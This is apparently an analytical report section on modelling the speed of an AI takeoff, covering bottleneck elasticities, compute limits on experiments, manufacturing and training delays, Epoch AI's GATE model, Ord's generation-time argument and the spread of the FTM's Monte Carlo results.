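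The FTM applies this function to tasks, treating each task as a separate input. When AI takes over a share *x* of them and does just enough to keep pace, output rises by the minimum factor of 1/(1 − *x*), because people concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI labour is unlimited, its tasks drop out of the average and output reaches its ceiling. Davidson's formula in the summary from Open Philanthropy gives both ends of the range:

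1/(1 − *x*) ≤ increase in output ≤ 1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of all tasks therefore raises output by a factor of between 2 and 8, reaching 8 if AI labour on the automated half is unlimited.

The table gives the upper limit for several values of ρ. The last row gives the lower limit, which does not depend on ρ.

| ρ | σ | 20% of tasks automated | 50% automated | 75% automated |
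|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 3.8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| −0.5 (Davidson's best guess) | 0.67 | 1.95 | 8 | 64 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 4 | 16 |
| −2.33 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Lower limit | Any | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |

The choice of ρ matters more as automation advances. Moving ρ from −0.5 to −0.2 doubles the upper limit at 20% automation, but multiplies it by 8 at 50% and by 64 at 75%.

These limits assume unlimited AI labour, so they exaggerate how sensitive output is to ρ in practice. Suppose AI does half of all tasks and puts a hundred times as much work into each one as people put into each of theirs. Output then rises 6.6-fold if ρ is −0.5 and 12-fold if it is −0.2. These results differ by less than a factor of two, while the upper limits differ by a factor of eight. Davidson expects developers to run a great many AI systems on research, and the FTM lets software research use up to about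 20% of the world's computing power to run them.

The lower limit depends on people moving to the remaining tasks. In the FTM, they move instantly, which Davidson accepts is unrealistic. Delays in moving would slow takeoff, though probably less in AI research than in the wider economy, because AI is more likely to take over parts of a researcher's job than to eliminate a whole occupation such as truck driving.

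*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) calculates the effect of better AI on the speed of research when the budget is fixed. If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by 1% multiplied by the share of the budget spent on machines. This share falls as the machines improve, because the scarce human work takes up more of the spending. With half of the tasks automated and ρ at −0.5, machines as cost-effective as people take half of the budget. Machines a thousand times as cost-effective take only 9%, so improving them by another 1% speeds up research by less than 0.1%.

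Progress therefore depends heavily on whether AI learns to do new tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes this from improvements that only make AI cheaper to run. In Davidson's formula, shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do by 1% raises the upper limit on output by about 3%, whereas cheaper AI only brings output closer to that limit.

### The physical capital limit

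The FTM assigns a fixed share of tasks to machines and equipment. This sets another limit on output and research, which even unlimited AGI cannot raise until the economy builds more capital. Davidson's "wild guess" is that with unlimited AGI and no new equipment, world output would rise about 6-fold and the pace of hardware research about 100-fold.

Small changes to either input in the ceiling formula can change the result greatly. If capital has a weight of 0.5 and ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 times the starting output. With a weight of 0.3 and a ρ of −0.25, it is 123 times. Someone who found −0.4 too pessimistic for the economy and chose −0.25, keeping the weight at 0.5, would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to 16 times the starting output.

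Davidson used a thought experiment to arrive at the large difference between output and research. In it, the most talented people are copied into computers, and billions of copies run at a hundred times human speed. The copies could speed up research enormously by designing better experiments and learning more from each result. But if they had to provide goods and services with today's technology, they would soon run short of factories, vehicles and buildings.

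The limit on output slows economic takeoff directly, but it affects capability takeoff mainly through training budgets, which rise in proportion to output. Even the full sixfold increase in output would add less than 0.8 OOMs to a training run, while the central estimate of the gap is 4 OOMs. Better algorithms and chips have to cover most of that gap, and the equipment limit on hardware research is much looser than the limit on output.

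The economy can still grow very fast under the limit on output. A sixfold increase equals about ten years of growth at 20% a year, the rate that marks the end of Davidson's impact takeoff. But the limit reduces the benefit of each further addition of AI labour, so sustaining such growth requires new capital, which takes time to build, or better technology.

### How far the hardest tasks hold back the economy

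Two economic models from 2026 assume tighter bottlenecks than the FTM does. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls tasks "weak links" because output can never be much larger than the scarcest one allows. It sets σ at 0.3, equivalent to a ρ of −2.33.

They begin with an extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive tasks. About two thirds of US output is paid to labour, and they assume that cognitive tasks make up half of that work, or a third of the economy. Output rises by only 18%, because the other two thirds of the economy does not change. With Davidson's ρ, the same calculation gives an increase of 125%.

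That 18% does not account for displaced workers. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, the formula would give a gain of about 48%, still with no new machines. Even if AI were infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and the other 5% stayed unchanged, output would rise only 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3, compared with 400-fold at Davidson's value.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate growth with a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. They run the model for two rates of machine improvement.

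| | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Effect on income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Even if machines improve as fast as computers have, the explosion takes about 40 years from the simulation's start in 2020, because it happens only when the last weak links disappear. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model. In the private-business version, that scenario is indistinguishable from full automation for about 75 years, so it would be hard to tell early from growth statistics which one the economy was heading for.

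The historical part of the work supports the emphasis on new tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with better machines for the old tasks.

That estimate depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each period. If automation went half as fast as the tool reported, machines' estimated lead over people in yearly productivity growth at these tasks falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The simulated dates are therefore much less certain than the general point that a few unautomated tasks can hold back a whole economy.

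These results conflict with the FTM's mainly because of different assumptions about how soon AI will take over the hardest tasks. In Davidson's central scenario, AI does all cognitive tasks within years of doing 20% of them. A low ρ then delays growth only briefly, and physical capital becomes the remaining limit. If automating the last few per cent takes decades, ρ determines how much the economy gains in the meantime. A bottleneck in human tasks and a wide gap between partial and full automation therefore reinforce each other. An analysis that varies ρ with the gap fixed at 4 OOMs would miss much of the effect.

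*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extends only to 2030 and sets σ at 0.5 (equivalently, ρ at −1). It assumes a pace of AI progress for each scenario and assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. The table weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2024.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
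| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of each task done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Rise in output compared with no AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and output grows by 15% a year, close to Davidson's 20% mark. The total gain is still modest for so much automation. Davidson's simplified formula gives an increase of at least 43% when AI takes over 30% of tasks. That figure is higher partly because the formula leaves out physical capital, which in Korinek and colleagues' model accounts for 40% of income and becomes scarcer as AI spreads.

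Faster research plays only a small role in Korinek and colleagues' model. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6% by 2030, because physical tasks hold research back and extra research takes decades to have its full effect. This result is little help in estimating how fast AI could improve itself, because each scenario fixes AI's capabilities in advance and research can't change them. Korinek and colleagues describe their innovation effects as probably a lower bound. They also leave out rapid advances in robotics, which could remove some of the physical bottlenecks.

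There is little evidence for any particular value of σ. Korinek and colleagues base their value of 0.5 on a single estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling. Economy-wide estimates also may not apply to AI research, where the scarce input may be different.

### Compute for experiments

In software research, AI labour cannot replace the computation used in experiments. AI systems can propose thousands of new training methods, but testing each one uses chips that could have run another test. Davidson describes the resulting objection in the Forethought essay, which is that with a fixed stock of chips, researchers can improve their choice of experiments only so far before progress slows.

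A shortage of compute for experiments could matter more for a fast takeoff than a shortage of factories, because it applies to the loop in which AI improves its own software. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for that loop to keep accelerating when the supply of chips is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is above 1, returns to research (*r*) must exceed 1, the usual threshold. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort. Progress can then accelerate without end only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

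A ceiling still leaves room for a large temporary speed-up if ρ is only slightly negative. Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight. Unlimited AI researchers could then raise research effort by these factors before running out of compute:

| ρ | σ | Largest increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |

A takeoff lasting a few years could end before a limit of 1,000 had much effect, but a limit of 2 or 4 would affect it almost immediately. Knowing that σ is below 1 is therefore not enough to estimate takeoff speed.

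### Two answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes, whereas if they barely changed the mix, the two are probably complements.

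Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using two definitions of the research input. When they defined it as total research compute, σ was 2.58, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes. When they defined it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A true value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

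The answers differ because compute became cheaper while experiments at the scale of the largest models became more expensive. Companies bought much more compute as its price fell, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at their scale rose even faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

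Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and methods.

| Version | σ with total compute | σ with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

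In the left-hand column, changing how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute brings σ below 1, although the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the true value is above or below 1. Their description of the results as qualitatively similar in every case therefore holds only for the right-hand column, and the finding that compute and researchers are substitutes is less robust than the main estimate suggests.

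The estimates for frontier-size experiments have a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company always used one unit of it for every three units of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant, so the data cannot show the effect of changing it. The regression in effect tests only whether companies employed fewer people, at a given scale of training, when labour became relatively expensive.

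The ratio itself is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. The definitions may differ, and a wrong ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates if it stayed constant. But if the share going to experiments rose or fell over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for frontier-size experiments could be badly wrong.

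Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also treats as unresolved whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If small experiments predict results at large scale, total compute is the better measure and the compute bottleneck is weak; otherwise the bottleneck is strong.

### Why the bottleneck may be looser than estimates suggest

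Davidson argues that economists' estimates of a negative ρ mostly describe the short run, when firms have had little time to change how they work. With more time, firms can redesign production to need less of whatever is scarce, so short-run estimates may overstate how much scarce inputs limit output. AI researchers might do this by planning experiments more carefully, running smaller ones and stopping unpromising ones early.

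How much this adaptation helps a fast takeoff depends on who does it. If people need several years to reorganise the work, a takeoff of a few months would be over before they finished. AI researchers that think much faster than people might find ways to save compute much sooner, although they would still have to wait for experiments to run.

History gives some support to a weak bottleneck. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and a shortage of compute or researchers has not stopped progress. Davidson found this argument compelling and took it as a reason to put ρ above −0.2, if total compute is the right input. The argument is weaker if the right input is the number of frontier-size experiments, which may have changed much less.

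Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute needed for experiments, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them as software improves. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, an algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also lets a developer train a more capable model with the same chips. If researchers can learn only from experiments at this new frontier, the number of useful experiments a company can run does not rise.

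In the same model, the compute bottleneck would ease without any new chips if AI kept getting better at learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed ability to do this does not change σ or the conditions for an explosion.

*TasteVal* (2026) measures a related skill, how efficiently AI researchers use compute for experiments. In one test, after starting each experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking until the experiment finished or the model had produced at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text). It began to predict numerical results in advance, list reasons for stopping experiments early and search the literature more widely. It used compute an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency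 gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Even a 2.18-fold gain would be small compared with the increase in AI labour that full automation would bring.

Cunningham and colleagues connect the bottleneck to how companies divide their research budgets. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage increase in research effort from using 1% more of that input. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% and think it is increasing.

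In their model, this effect equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that older studies put at between 0.15 and 0.3. Even with the higher factor, the effect reaches 15% only if that share is at least half, which cannot happen if experiments continue to take up most of the budget. There are no public data on what companies now spend on running AI researchers, so outsiders cannot tell how far companies are from that share.

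The most direct way to measure σ would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, but less so with AI labour than with human labour. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a great deal, then compute and researchers are strong complements, and a shortage of chips will soon limit what AI researchers can do.

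## Manufacturing delays, training time and the growth of investment

The limits on output and research discussed so far restrict how much AI labour can achieve with existing machines and chips. A delay doesn't change these limits, but it postpones the benefit of each improvement. Limits matter most when AI labour is abundant, and delays when everything else is fast. For example, if a chip factory can make 1,000 chips a month but produces its first chips two years after construction starts, the monthly capacity is a limit and the two years are a delay.

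### Where the delays occur

An improvement in AI passes through several stages before it speeds up the next improvement. Manufacturers have to turn a new chip design into a product, sometimes in a new factory. Construction firms build data centres and connect them to power. Developers train a model on the new chips, research teams start using it, and people whose tasks it takes over move to other work.

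| Stage | Treatment in the FTM | Effect of a longer delay on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| From chip design to production | One year, with a range from 0 to 2.5 | Slower |
| Building chip factories | Partly in the one-year delay and partly in the growth of chip spending | Slower |
| Building data centres and supplying power | No separate delay | Slower |
| Training a model | No separate delay | Slower |
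| Putting a model to use | No delay | Slower for capability, possibly faster for impact |
| Moving staff to tasks AI cannot do | No delay | Slower |

The one-year figure is an average. Existing production lines can make some new designs almost at once, while others need a new factory, which takes about two and a half years to build. The delay could be longer during a rush to expand, because the companies that make chip-manufacturing machines might have to build new factories first. Even after a new chip goes on sale, it takes months or years to make enough copies to add much to the total stock. The FTM accounts for this by tracking the total stock of chips separately from yearly production.

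Delays in adopting AI can make takeoff faster or slower. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2035. If organisations take three years to adopt the weaker AI and six months to adopt the stronger, the effects arrive in 2033 and mid-2035. Impact takeoff then lasts two and a half years, half as long as capability takeoff. But slow adoption also reduces the weaker AI's contribution to research, which delays the stronger AI beyond 2035.

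According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson expects short delays in AI research and chip production because they don't deal directly with customers and so face less regulation and public resistance. Davidson lengthens takeoff by about 30% to allow for adoption, moving staff, and work the model leaves out, such as gathering data. That would raise the simulated median from 2.9 years to almost 4, but Davidson's personal median stays at about 3 because of the chance of a sudden jump in capability.

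### How one year of delay affects fast and slow takeoffs

The table adds a fixed one-year wait to takeoffs of different lengths. It assumes that the waits come one after another and that no other progress happens during them.

| Takeoff without the delay | With one wait | With three waits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1 month | 1 year and 1 month | 3 years and 1 month |

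A one-year wait adds 10% to a takeoff that would otherwise take ten years, but doubles one that would otherwise take a year. The total time can't fall below the wait, however fast the rest of the work becomes.

In practice, engineers design new chips while earlier designs are being manufactured. If each chip comes into use a year after it is designed, most of the chips designed during a ten-year takeoff still arrive before it ends. A takeoff of less than a year ends before any chip designed after its start comes into use.

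The one-year floor therefore applies only if takeoff needs chips that nobody has designed yet. Takeoff can be shorter if better software on existing chips is enough. This is one reason an analysis that varies only the manufacturing delay could find a small effect. The delay mainly rules out a fast takeoff that depends on new chips, and other inputs determine whether a fast takeoff can happen without them.

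### How fast investment grows

In the FTM, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years after wake-up. Davidson based this assumption on the growth of semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. All three concern how fast an industry can expand, so the assumption already includes some of the delay in building factories.

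Spending has recently grown faster than the FTM's rate of doubling every three years. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for a newer Epoch AI model, estimates investment in AI computing at roughly $200 billion in 2024, based on major companies' spending. At the FTM's rate, investment would grow by about $50 billion the following year and reach about $320 billion in 2026. The asset manager PIMCO estimates that AI-related activity contributed about half a percentage point to US economic growth in the first half of 2025. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is an increase of roughly $150 billion a year, three times the increase at the FTM's rate. The two figures differ in scope, since PIMCO's covers only the US and includes more than chips. PIMCO's figure also understates the rise in spending, because imported servers do not add to US output.

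Faster growth in spending would shorten takeoff moderately. Spending that doubles every three years adds 0.1 OOMs a year to the growth of effective compute, and spending that doubles every year adds 0.3. In Davidson's calculation without automation, effective compute grows by a total of 0.4 OOMs a year once developers can no longer raise their share of the world's chips. If spending doubled every year instead of every three years, the total would rise to 0.6, and the time to cross a gap of 4 OOMs would fall from 10 years to 6.7. This assumes that suppliers can turn the extra money into chips without raising prices.

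Davidson assumes that annual spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year after wake-up. This is a guess based on past growth in hardware and other research, and in US defence and space research after the Second World War. This growth takes years to have much effect because progress in the FTM depends on cumulative spending, which had been growing at only about 5% a year.

A sudden jump in spending would work much faster. If cumulative spending grows by 5% a year, annual spending equals 5% of the total, so doubling annual spending immediately raises that growth to 10%. With returns of 5, computation per dollar would then double every 1.4 years instead of every 2.8. Davidson considers a one-off increase of this size plausible and finds the FTM's forecast "a little slow", but doubts that the industry could use so much extra money productively. The size of the first jump may therefore matter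 more than the growth rate that follows it, at least if takeoff lasts only a few years.

### GATE and the price of building quickly

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) replaces wake-up with a planner who looks ahead. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, computing equipment, hardware research, software research and other capital, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner values future consumption somewhat less than present consumption.

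The rest of the model resembles the FTM, with the same loop between effective compute, automation and output. By default, AI can already do 10% of tasks, full automation takes 10^36.5 operations, and the gap is about 6 OOMs. Epoch AI measures effective compute relative to 2025 software, but takes the requirement for full automation from Cotra's estimates for 2020 algorithms. Studies that Epoch AI cites found that algorithms improved by about 0.4 OOMs a year, which adds up to about 2 OOMs from 2020 to 2025, so GATE makes AGI that much harder to reach than Cotra's figures imply.

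GATE represents manufacturing delays as extra costs. Let *x* be the new compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. The average price of that compute, as a multiple of the normal price, is

[(1 + *ax*)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ*ax*)

The input *a* is the number of years a large expansion would normally take, and χ (chi) determines how steeply the price rises when the planner tries to go faster. Epoch AI sets *a* at 2 years because a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 found that construction took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. The default for χ is 4, based on a judgement that AI chips are much harder to produce quickly than ordinary capital, for which GATE makes the price rise less steeply.

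The table applies the formula to the default values and to the two ends of Epoch AI's ranges.

| New compute in a year, as a share of the stock | Low costs (*a* = 1, χ = 3) | Default (*a* = 2, χ = 4) | High costs (*a* = 4, χ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times the normal price | 2.0 times | 6.2 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 3.8 times | 24 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times | 10 times | 156 times |
| 200% | 4.3 times | 39 times | 1,476 times |

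These costs greatly reduce what a surge of investment can achieve. Suppose the planner is adding 50% to the stock each year and then spends 50 times as much. The amount of compute added each year grows only by a factor of about three to eight, to about 140% of the stock with high costs, 210% with the default and 390% with low costs.

Unlike the FTM's one-year delay, these costs never make it impossible to build sooner. A planner in GATE who expects large enough benefits can pay to expand at any speed, so manufacturing sets no minimum length for takeoff. For an expansion over five or ten years, a rising price reasonably describes what happens when buyers compete for scarce factories and machines. It is less convincing for an expansion over a few months, because no payment could produce a finished factory that quickly.

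### What foresight does to investment

GATE's planner knows in advance how much compute each level of automation needs, so it invests before AI produces much value. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, suggests that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. At the FTM's pace of doubling every three years, that increase would take about 17 years.

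In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The planner spends this much because human workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would produce much of that value after full automation. The simulated world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

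Making the model's investors more realistic lowers early investment mainly when they doubt that full automation is possible. If developers capture only a tenth of the benefit of their research, investment in the first year barely changes. If investors also think there is an even chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, first-year investment falls to about 15% of world output.

Growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, even with a third obstacle, that workers who lose their tasks never move to others. Without any of the three obstacles, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. In both versions, growth still exceeds 30% a year near full automation.

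The $25 trillion is more than a hundred times what the major companies spent on AI computing in 2024. Potlogea and Ho cannot identify the main reason for this gap, but treat it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt that real investors behave like the planner. Epoch AI itself advises against treating GATE's results as precise predictions.

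Foresight may also affect the date of AGI and the length of takeoff differently. Early investment brings AGI forward, but if spending is already near its peak when AI reaches 20% of tasks, it has less room to grow during takeoff. Similarly, developers who already use most of the world's chips cannot increase their share much. In the FTM, wake-up occurs at 6% of tasks, so more of the growth in spending falls within takeoff.

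### The time round the loop

Many growth models treat feedback as instantaneous, so the smallest improvement immediately starts to speed up the next. Ord argues that this makes it look too easy to achieve growth towards a vertical asymptote, a date at which a quantity in the model becomes infinite. Whether growth can reach one depends on the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop.

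Suppose an AI system's capability is 2 on some scale, and each generation improves it by the square of its current capability. If each generation takes a fixed time, capability goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then over 3 million, but it always stays finite. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after half a generation, before the first improved system exists.

The same reasoning applies to any rule for the size of the jumps. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Growth can become infinite in a limited time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

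It also has to shrink fast enough. If the generations take 1 year, then half a year, then a quarter and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total has no upper bound, even though the generation time still approaches zero. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
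2. Capability eventually passes every finite level if the generations continue.

Large jumps cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. In the standard equation of growth economics, growth that is faster than exponential always becomes infinite. But when Ord includes the length of the loop, such growth normally keeps accelerating without becoming infinite.

Manufacturing delays weaken any forecast of infinite growth at a particular date. In one simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, for example, growth becomes infinite within six years. If each round of the hardware feedback needs a new chip factory that takes two years to build, only three rounds fit into that time.

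Whether growth ever becomes infinite is still a poor guide to the length of takeoff, as two examples from Ord show. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability *C* by 2^*C*. Growth never becomes infinite, yet starting from 1, capability has more than 600 digits after about two years. In the second, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Growth becomes infinite, but only after about a century, and after seven years capability has risen by just 7.2.

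The shortest possible generation time is more informative. Ord describes a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI systems improve the chips they run on. Each generation doubles computing speed, which halves the time the next one takes. The first generation takes two years, so speed becomes infinite after four. The table shows what happens if the generation time stops falling at some minimum.

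| Shortest possible generation | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| One month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years |
| Six months | 7.0 years | 12.0 years |
| One year | 11.0 years | 21.0 years |

A minimum of one month rules out infinite growth but adds only about four months to the time for a thousandfold improvement. A minimum of one year adds seven years.

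Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He expects that a more plausible explosion would start at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortened generation times, and then settle into a much faster but steady exponential once they could get no shorter. Growth would eventually level off as AI approached a limit on its capability. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year, so takeoff could be too fast to manage without infinite growth.

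Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Doubling time, the more familiar measure, would not be enough, because it can shrink towards zero as improvements get larger, even if each generation takes just as long.

### Training time in a software-driven takeoff

The generation time for software depends partly on how long it takes to train a new model. Davidson expects software efficiency to double in a month or less early in the year after AGI. With monthly doublings, a model that took three months to train would finish with software three doublings, or a factor of eight, out of date.

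Eth and Davidson considered how AI could reduce this problem by making its own training faster. Developers can use more efficient software to train a more capable model in the same time, or to train an equally capable one sooner. If they split the gain between the two, each new model takes less time to train and is still more capable than the last.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much time this could save. Suppose training takes three months at first and each new generation of software is four times as efficient. The goal is to increase the effective compute in a training run about a thousandfold with a fixed stock of chips.

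| Use of the software gains | Training runs | Total training time | Software improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for capability | 5 | 15 months | 3 OOMs |
| Half for capability, half for speed | 10 | 6 months | 6 OOMs |
| The same, but no run can be shorter than two weeks | 10 | 9 months | 6 OOMs |

Faster training saves between six and nine months but requires a thousand times as much improvement in software. If software is close to its limits, or if improvements are getting harder to find, developers may be unable to improve it that much. The calculation leaves out the time for research between runs, and including it would lengthen every case.

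Training time is therefore unlikely to stop a software-driven takeoff, but it could prevent one that lasts only a few weeks. Davidson and Houlden likewise found that their broad conclusion holds when they include retraining. But they mainly asked how much progress would happen in a year, and training time matters more for a burst lasting a few months.

Developers can also make some improvements without training a new model from scratch, either by training an existing model further or by rewriting its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and organises its work. Neither the FTM nor GATE includes the length of a training run. Epoch AI justifies this for GATE partly by noting that developers can use early versions of a model while training continues. Omitting training time is reasonable for a takeoff that lasts several years, but it leaves out an important constraint on one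 that lasts several months.

### Why software and hardware loops run at different speeds

Better software can get more out of every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only as manufacturers make new chips. Once developers have an algorithm that runs AI twice as efficiently, they can copy it to all their machines and almost immediately double the number of AI researchers they can run.

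Even after production starts, a better chip design raises total computing power gradually. Suppose a new chip is twice as powerful as the old one, and companies buy it only to replace chips that wear out, at GATE's rate of 30% a year. Total computing power is then 26% higher after one year, 45% higher after two and 59% higher after three. An equivalent software improvement gives the full 100% increase immediately. Companies that expand their stock of chips would benefit from the new design sooner, but still not all at once.

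Increasing chip production takes longer than changing a chip's design because it requires factories and the specialised machines inside them. Ord's examples of generation times vary widely. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, while improving the main phase of a model's training takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades. The fastest loops also have the narrowest scope, so an AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also improved.

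These differences make software the more likely main source of progress in a takeoff of a year or less. Hardware could still contribute if AI had been helping chip designers for some time beforehand. In the FTM's median results, computation per dollar doubles every 2.7 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every 0.3 years when it is one year away. But Davidson notes that if chip companies are slow to adopt the weaker systems, AGI could arrive before AI has done much to improve hardware.

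## Varying all inputs together, and why combinations of extremes need caution

Training requirements, returns to research, bottlenecks and manufacturing delays are all uncertain, so a forecaster who wants a range for the length of takeoff has to vary them together. The FTM's Monte Carlo analysis does this in 10,000 runs, each with its own set of inputs.

### How the FTM draws its inputs

For almost every input, the program gives each side of Davidson's best guess a 50% chance. It then draws a value between the best guess and the end of the range on that side, using a *log-uniform* distribution, in which each doubling within that span is equally likely. Suppose an input has a best guess of 10, a conservative value of 5 and an aggressive value of 40. Half of the draws fall between 5 and 10, a quarter between 10 and 20, and a quarter between 20 and 40.

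This makes the best guess the median, even when the range is lopsided. No draw can fall outside the range, but values near its ends are fairly common. If the gap runs from 1 to 8 OOMs with a best guess of 4, a sixth of the draws are below 2 and an eighth are above 7.

Training requirements are the exception. Davidson took Cotra's distribution, moved it up by one order of magnitude, and cut from 10% to 4% the chance that AGI needs more computation than evolution used.

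The draws also depend on each other. The summary from Open Philanthropy lists three main correlations:

- If investment in one area of AI grows quickly, investment in the others tends to as well. This is the strongest link.
- High training requirements tend to go with a wide gap. If AGI needs an expensive approach such as long-horizon training, AI can probably do 20% of tasks with much less.
- Low training requirements tend to go with fast growth in investment, which would start from a lower base.

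Each of these pairs input values that both shorten takeoff, so they make very short and very long takeoffs more common. The second also makes very early and very late AGI dates less common, because high requirements delay AGI and a wide gap brings it forward. Three scenarios that Davidson published pair requirements of about 10³³, 10³⁶ and 10³⁹ operations with gaps of 3, 4 and 6 OOMs. Full automation occurs in 2038, 2044 and 2050 in the FTM, so a millionfold increase in the requirement, combined with a wider gap, adds only 12 years.

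### The spread of results

The table gives the time from 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks, for runs that reach full automation before 2100.

| Share of runs with a shorter takeoff | Years | Compared with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 9.7 times shorter |
| 10% | 0.8 | 3.6 times shorter |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.4 times shorter |
| 50% | 2.9 | |
| 80% | 7.6 | 2.6 times longer |
| 90% | 12.5 | 4.3 times longer |
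| 99% | 28 | 9.7 times longer |

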